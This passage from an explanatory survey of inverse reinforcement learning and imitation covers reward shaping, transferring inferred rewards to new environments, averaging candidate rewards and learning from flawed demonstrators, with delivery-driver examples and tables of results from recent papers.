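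Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, used only demonstrations, which consisted of questions and expert answers without the experts' reasoning. One language model played two roles. As the policy, it wrote out its reasoning and an answer. As the critic, it compared that answer with the expert's and either picked one as the expert's or declared a tie. Reinforcement learning rewarded the critic for picking correctly and the policy for having its answer picked instead, with a partial reward for ties.

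| Task | How hard it is to check an answer | Model size (parameters) | Gain over other methods without a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (make 24 from four numbers) | Much easier than solving | 1.5 billion | 13.7 points of accuracy |
| DeepMath (general mathematics) | Often as hard as solving | 7 billion | 8.2 points of accuracy |
| Poetry | No objective check | 7 billion | 19.1 points of win rate against expert poems |

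The gain was smaller in general mathematics than in Countdown, which fits the argument, but the two tests also used different model sizes. The critic saw the expert's answer to the same question, which a judge normally would not. The policy could also develop its own reasoning, while plain cloning only learned to state the answer. One of the rival methods did train on reasoning, but the untrained model had written that reasoning to accompany answers it already had. The experiment is good evidence that demonstrations can support more than cloning, but it does not establish that easier judging is the reason.

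### Comparing policies without the true cost

An inferred cost can also rank policies that the expert never used. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that a cloned policy is enough to rank them, as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. The result assumes that the expert follows the maximum entropy model and gives every action some probability. The log loss of each action, log(1/π*(a | s)), can then serve as its cost, because the difference in expected total cost between any two policies is the same as under the true cost.

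This works because the log loss and the true cost differ only by what researchers call *shaping*:

C̃(s, a) = C(s, a) + γE[φ(s′)] − φ(s),

where φ can be any bounded function of the state. Each state's φ is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so these terms cancel over a run, except for −φ at the starting state. Shaping therefore changes every policy's total by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

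### Why one environment is not enough

Shaping can change the ranking when the dynamics change, because the terms cancel only if each action still leads to the same states as before. Suppose a delivery driver leaves a depot by turning left or right and then takes either the main road or a back road. Two cost functions both fit the driver's behaviour:

| | Costs A | Costs B |
|---|---|---|
| Turning left | 1 | 1 |
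| Turning right | 2 | 5 |
| Main road | 4 | 4 |
| Back road | 6 | 3 |
| **Old junction:** left, then main road | 5 | 5 |
| **Old junction:** right, then back road | 8 | 8 |
| **New junction:** left, then back road | 7 | 4 |
| **New junction:** right, then main road | 6 | 9 |

B is A with a shaping term of φ = 3 for the back road. At the old junction, the two functions give the same totals, so no number of recordings could distinguish them. The city then rebuilds the junction so that each turn leads to the other road. The driver should now turn right under A but left under B. If A is correct, a planner that uses B takes the worse route, as does a clone that keeps turning left.

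As in the toll example, demonstrations under both sets of conditions would answer the question. Recordings from the old junction show only the sum of the extra costs of turning right and taking the back road, while recordings from the new junction show the difference between them.

### Tests in unseen environments

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) tested transfer in randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. Each training set contained ten environments with the same reward but different dynamics. After 100 demonstrations from a simulated expert, they tested each method in 1,000 new environments. The table shows the largest shortfall from the best possible performance, multiplied by 100, so lower is better. In the "even" sets, rewards transferred poorly between all pairs of environments.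 In the "uneven" sets, they transferred well between some pairs and poorly between others.

| Method | Source of demonstrations | Even sets | Uneven sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | One environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | One environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Generative adversarial imitation | One environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| RIME (one policy trained to cope with varied dynamics) | Several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |
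| Inverse reinforcement learning | All ten in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Environments chosen by the algorithm | 2.86 | 12.63 |

With demonstrations from a single environment, inferring the reward worked less well than cloning, even though the inverse method planned separately for each test environment while the cloned policy stayed the same.

Inference worked much better with demonstrations from several environments. On the even sets, RIME did nearly as well without inferring a reusable reward, so most of the improvement there may have come from the variety of the demonstrations. On the uneven sets, inference with well-chosen environments did far better than RIME. The table does not include a clone trained on demonstrations from all ten environments.

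For each available environment, the algorithm calculates how much the expert's behaviour would change if the reward weights were slightly different. It then requests a demonstration in the environment that would reveal most about the weights still uncertain after earlier demonstrations. In the delivery example, it would choose the new junction after enough recordings from the old one. Villin and colleagues prove that, after an initial phase, the error in the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, however many environments there are. If none of these environments reveals some part of the reward, more demonstrations cannot remove the resulting error in new environments where that part matters.

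In a second test with 100 small mazes, the algorithm needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as 100 collected from the mazes in turn. It often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. If such a maze was otherwise open, the expert wandered at random, which showed that all the cells it could reach had the same reward.

The conditions in both tests favoured inferring an objective, because the expert followed the assumed model exactly and the environments were small enough to solve without approximation.

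### Choosing an objective without more data

Developers cannot always collect demonstrations in a second environment. For that case, *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes averaging the rewards that fit the existing demonstrations, within certain limits. Picking any one reward that fits is risky, and preparing for the worst possible one can make the policy too cautious. Lazzati and Metelli choose the limits to avoid making some expert policies more likely than others before anyone has seen the data, which would happen if all rewards between −1 and 1 had equal weight.

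For an expert who follows the maximum entropy model, the average reward is log π*(a | s), apart from a change of scale. This is the log-probability that a clone learns. For a deterministic expert, the average reward is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for every other action in the same state.

Averaging over the possible objectives therefore leads back to repeating the expert's actions. In the delivery example, a driver who follows the maximum entropy model turns left 95% of the time at the old junction. The averaged objective gives turning left a cost of 0.05 and turning right a cost of 3.05, so the van would still turn left at the new junction. This differs from cloning because a planner can look ahead and move towards states where it can repeat more of the expert's actions.

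Lazzati and Metelli illustrated this in a grid world where the expert moved right for a few steps and then stopped. In the new environment, they reversed the controls, so the action "right" moved the learner left. The learner tried to repeat the demonstrated actions where it could. The simulation had no true reward to score this behaviour against. Repeating the actions would be right if the expert cared about the actions themselves, but possibly wrong if the expert wanted to reach a particular place.

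### Experts who make mistakes

Inference can also go wrong if the expert pursues the objective poorly. A cloned policy copies the expert's mistakes. A planner with the right objective could avoid them and outperform the expert, but the inferred objective may represent the mistakes as preferences. For example, a driver who doesn't know about a new bridge never crosses it. A maximum entropy model can fit this behaviour by giving the bridge a low reward, and the planner then avoids the bridge too. More recordings of the same driver would only strengthen the false conclusion.

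Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, propose a remedy that combines several flawed demonstrators. Somebody first has to state how far each demonstrator's performance could fall short of the best possible. The method then has three steps:

1. For each demonstrator, find all the rewards under which the shortfall stays within the stated limit.
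2. Keep only the rewards that satisfy the limits for all demonstrators.
3. From these, choose the reward under which the demonstrators outperform a poor baseline policy by the widest margin.

They tested it in a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts. In one version, each demonstrator knew a different shortcut and ignored the rest. A reward that made one shortcut unattractive would make the demonstrator who used it look worse than the limit allowed, so step 2 would tend to exclude that reward. In the other version, the first demonstrator knew one shortcut, the second knew two, and so on. The table shows how far the truly best policy falls short of the optimum under the inferred reward, with zero being ideal.

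| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one shortcut | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| Each knows one shortcut | Stated limits | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows one more than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one more than the last | Stated limits | 0.428 | 0.002 |

When each demonstrator knew only one shortcut, adding demonstrators barely helped the maximum entropy method. When the demonstrators' limits were stated, the inferred reward came close to favouring the best policy, although no demonstrator had used more than one shortcut. Kim and colleagues did not test cloning. If all 20 demonstrators reached a shortcut's entrance equally often, a clone trained on them with log loss would take that shortcut about one in every 20 times it got there.

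They found a similar difference with a language model that scored solutions to arithmetic problems. The problems required five software tools, and each of five demonstrators could use only one of them correctly. The maximum entropy model scored a correct solution higher than a nearly correct one only 32% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from a reward that scores all solutions equally. When the demonstrators' limits were stated, the average was 70%, and it rose to 75% when all five demonstrators contributed.

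Both tests measured the quality of the inferred reward, not the performance of a policy trained on it. The method also depends on stated limits, which recordings do not contain. A limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward, and one that is too loose excludes very little. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking the results on validation data, but they have no principled way to set the limits.
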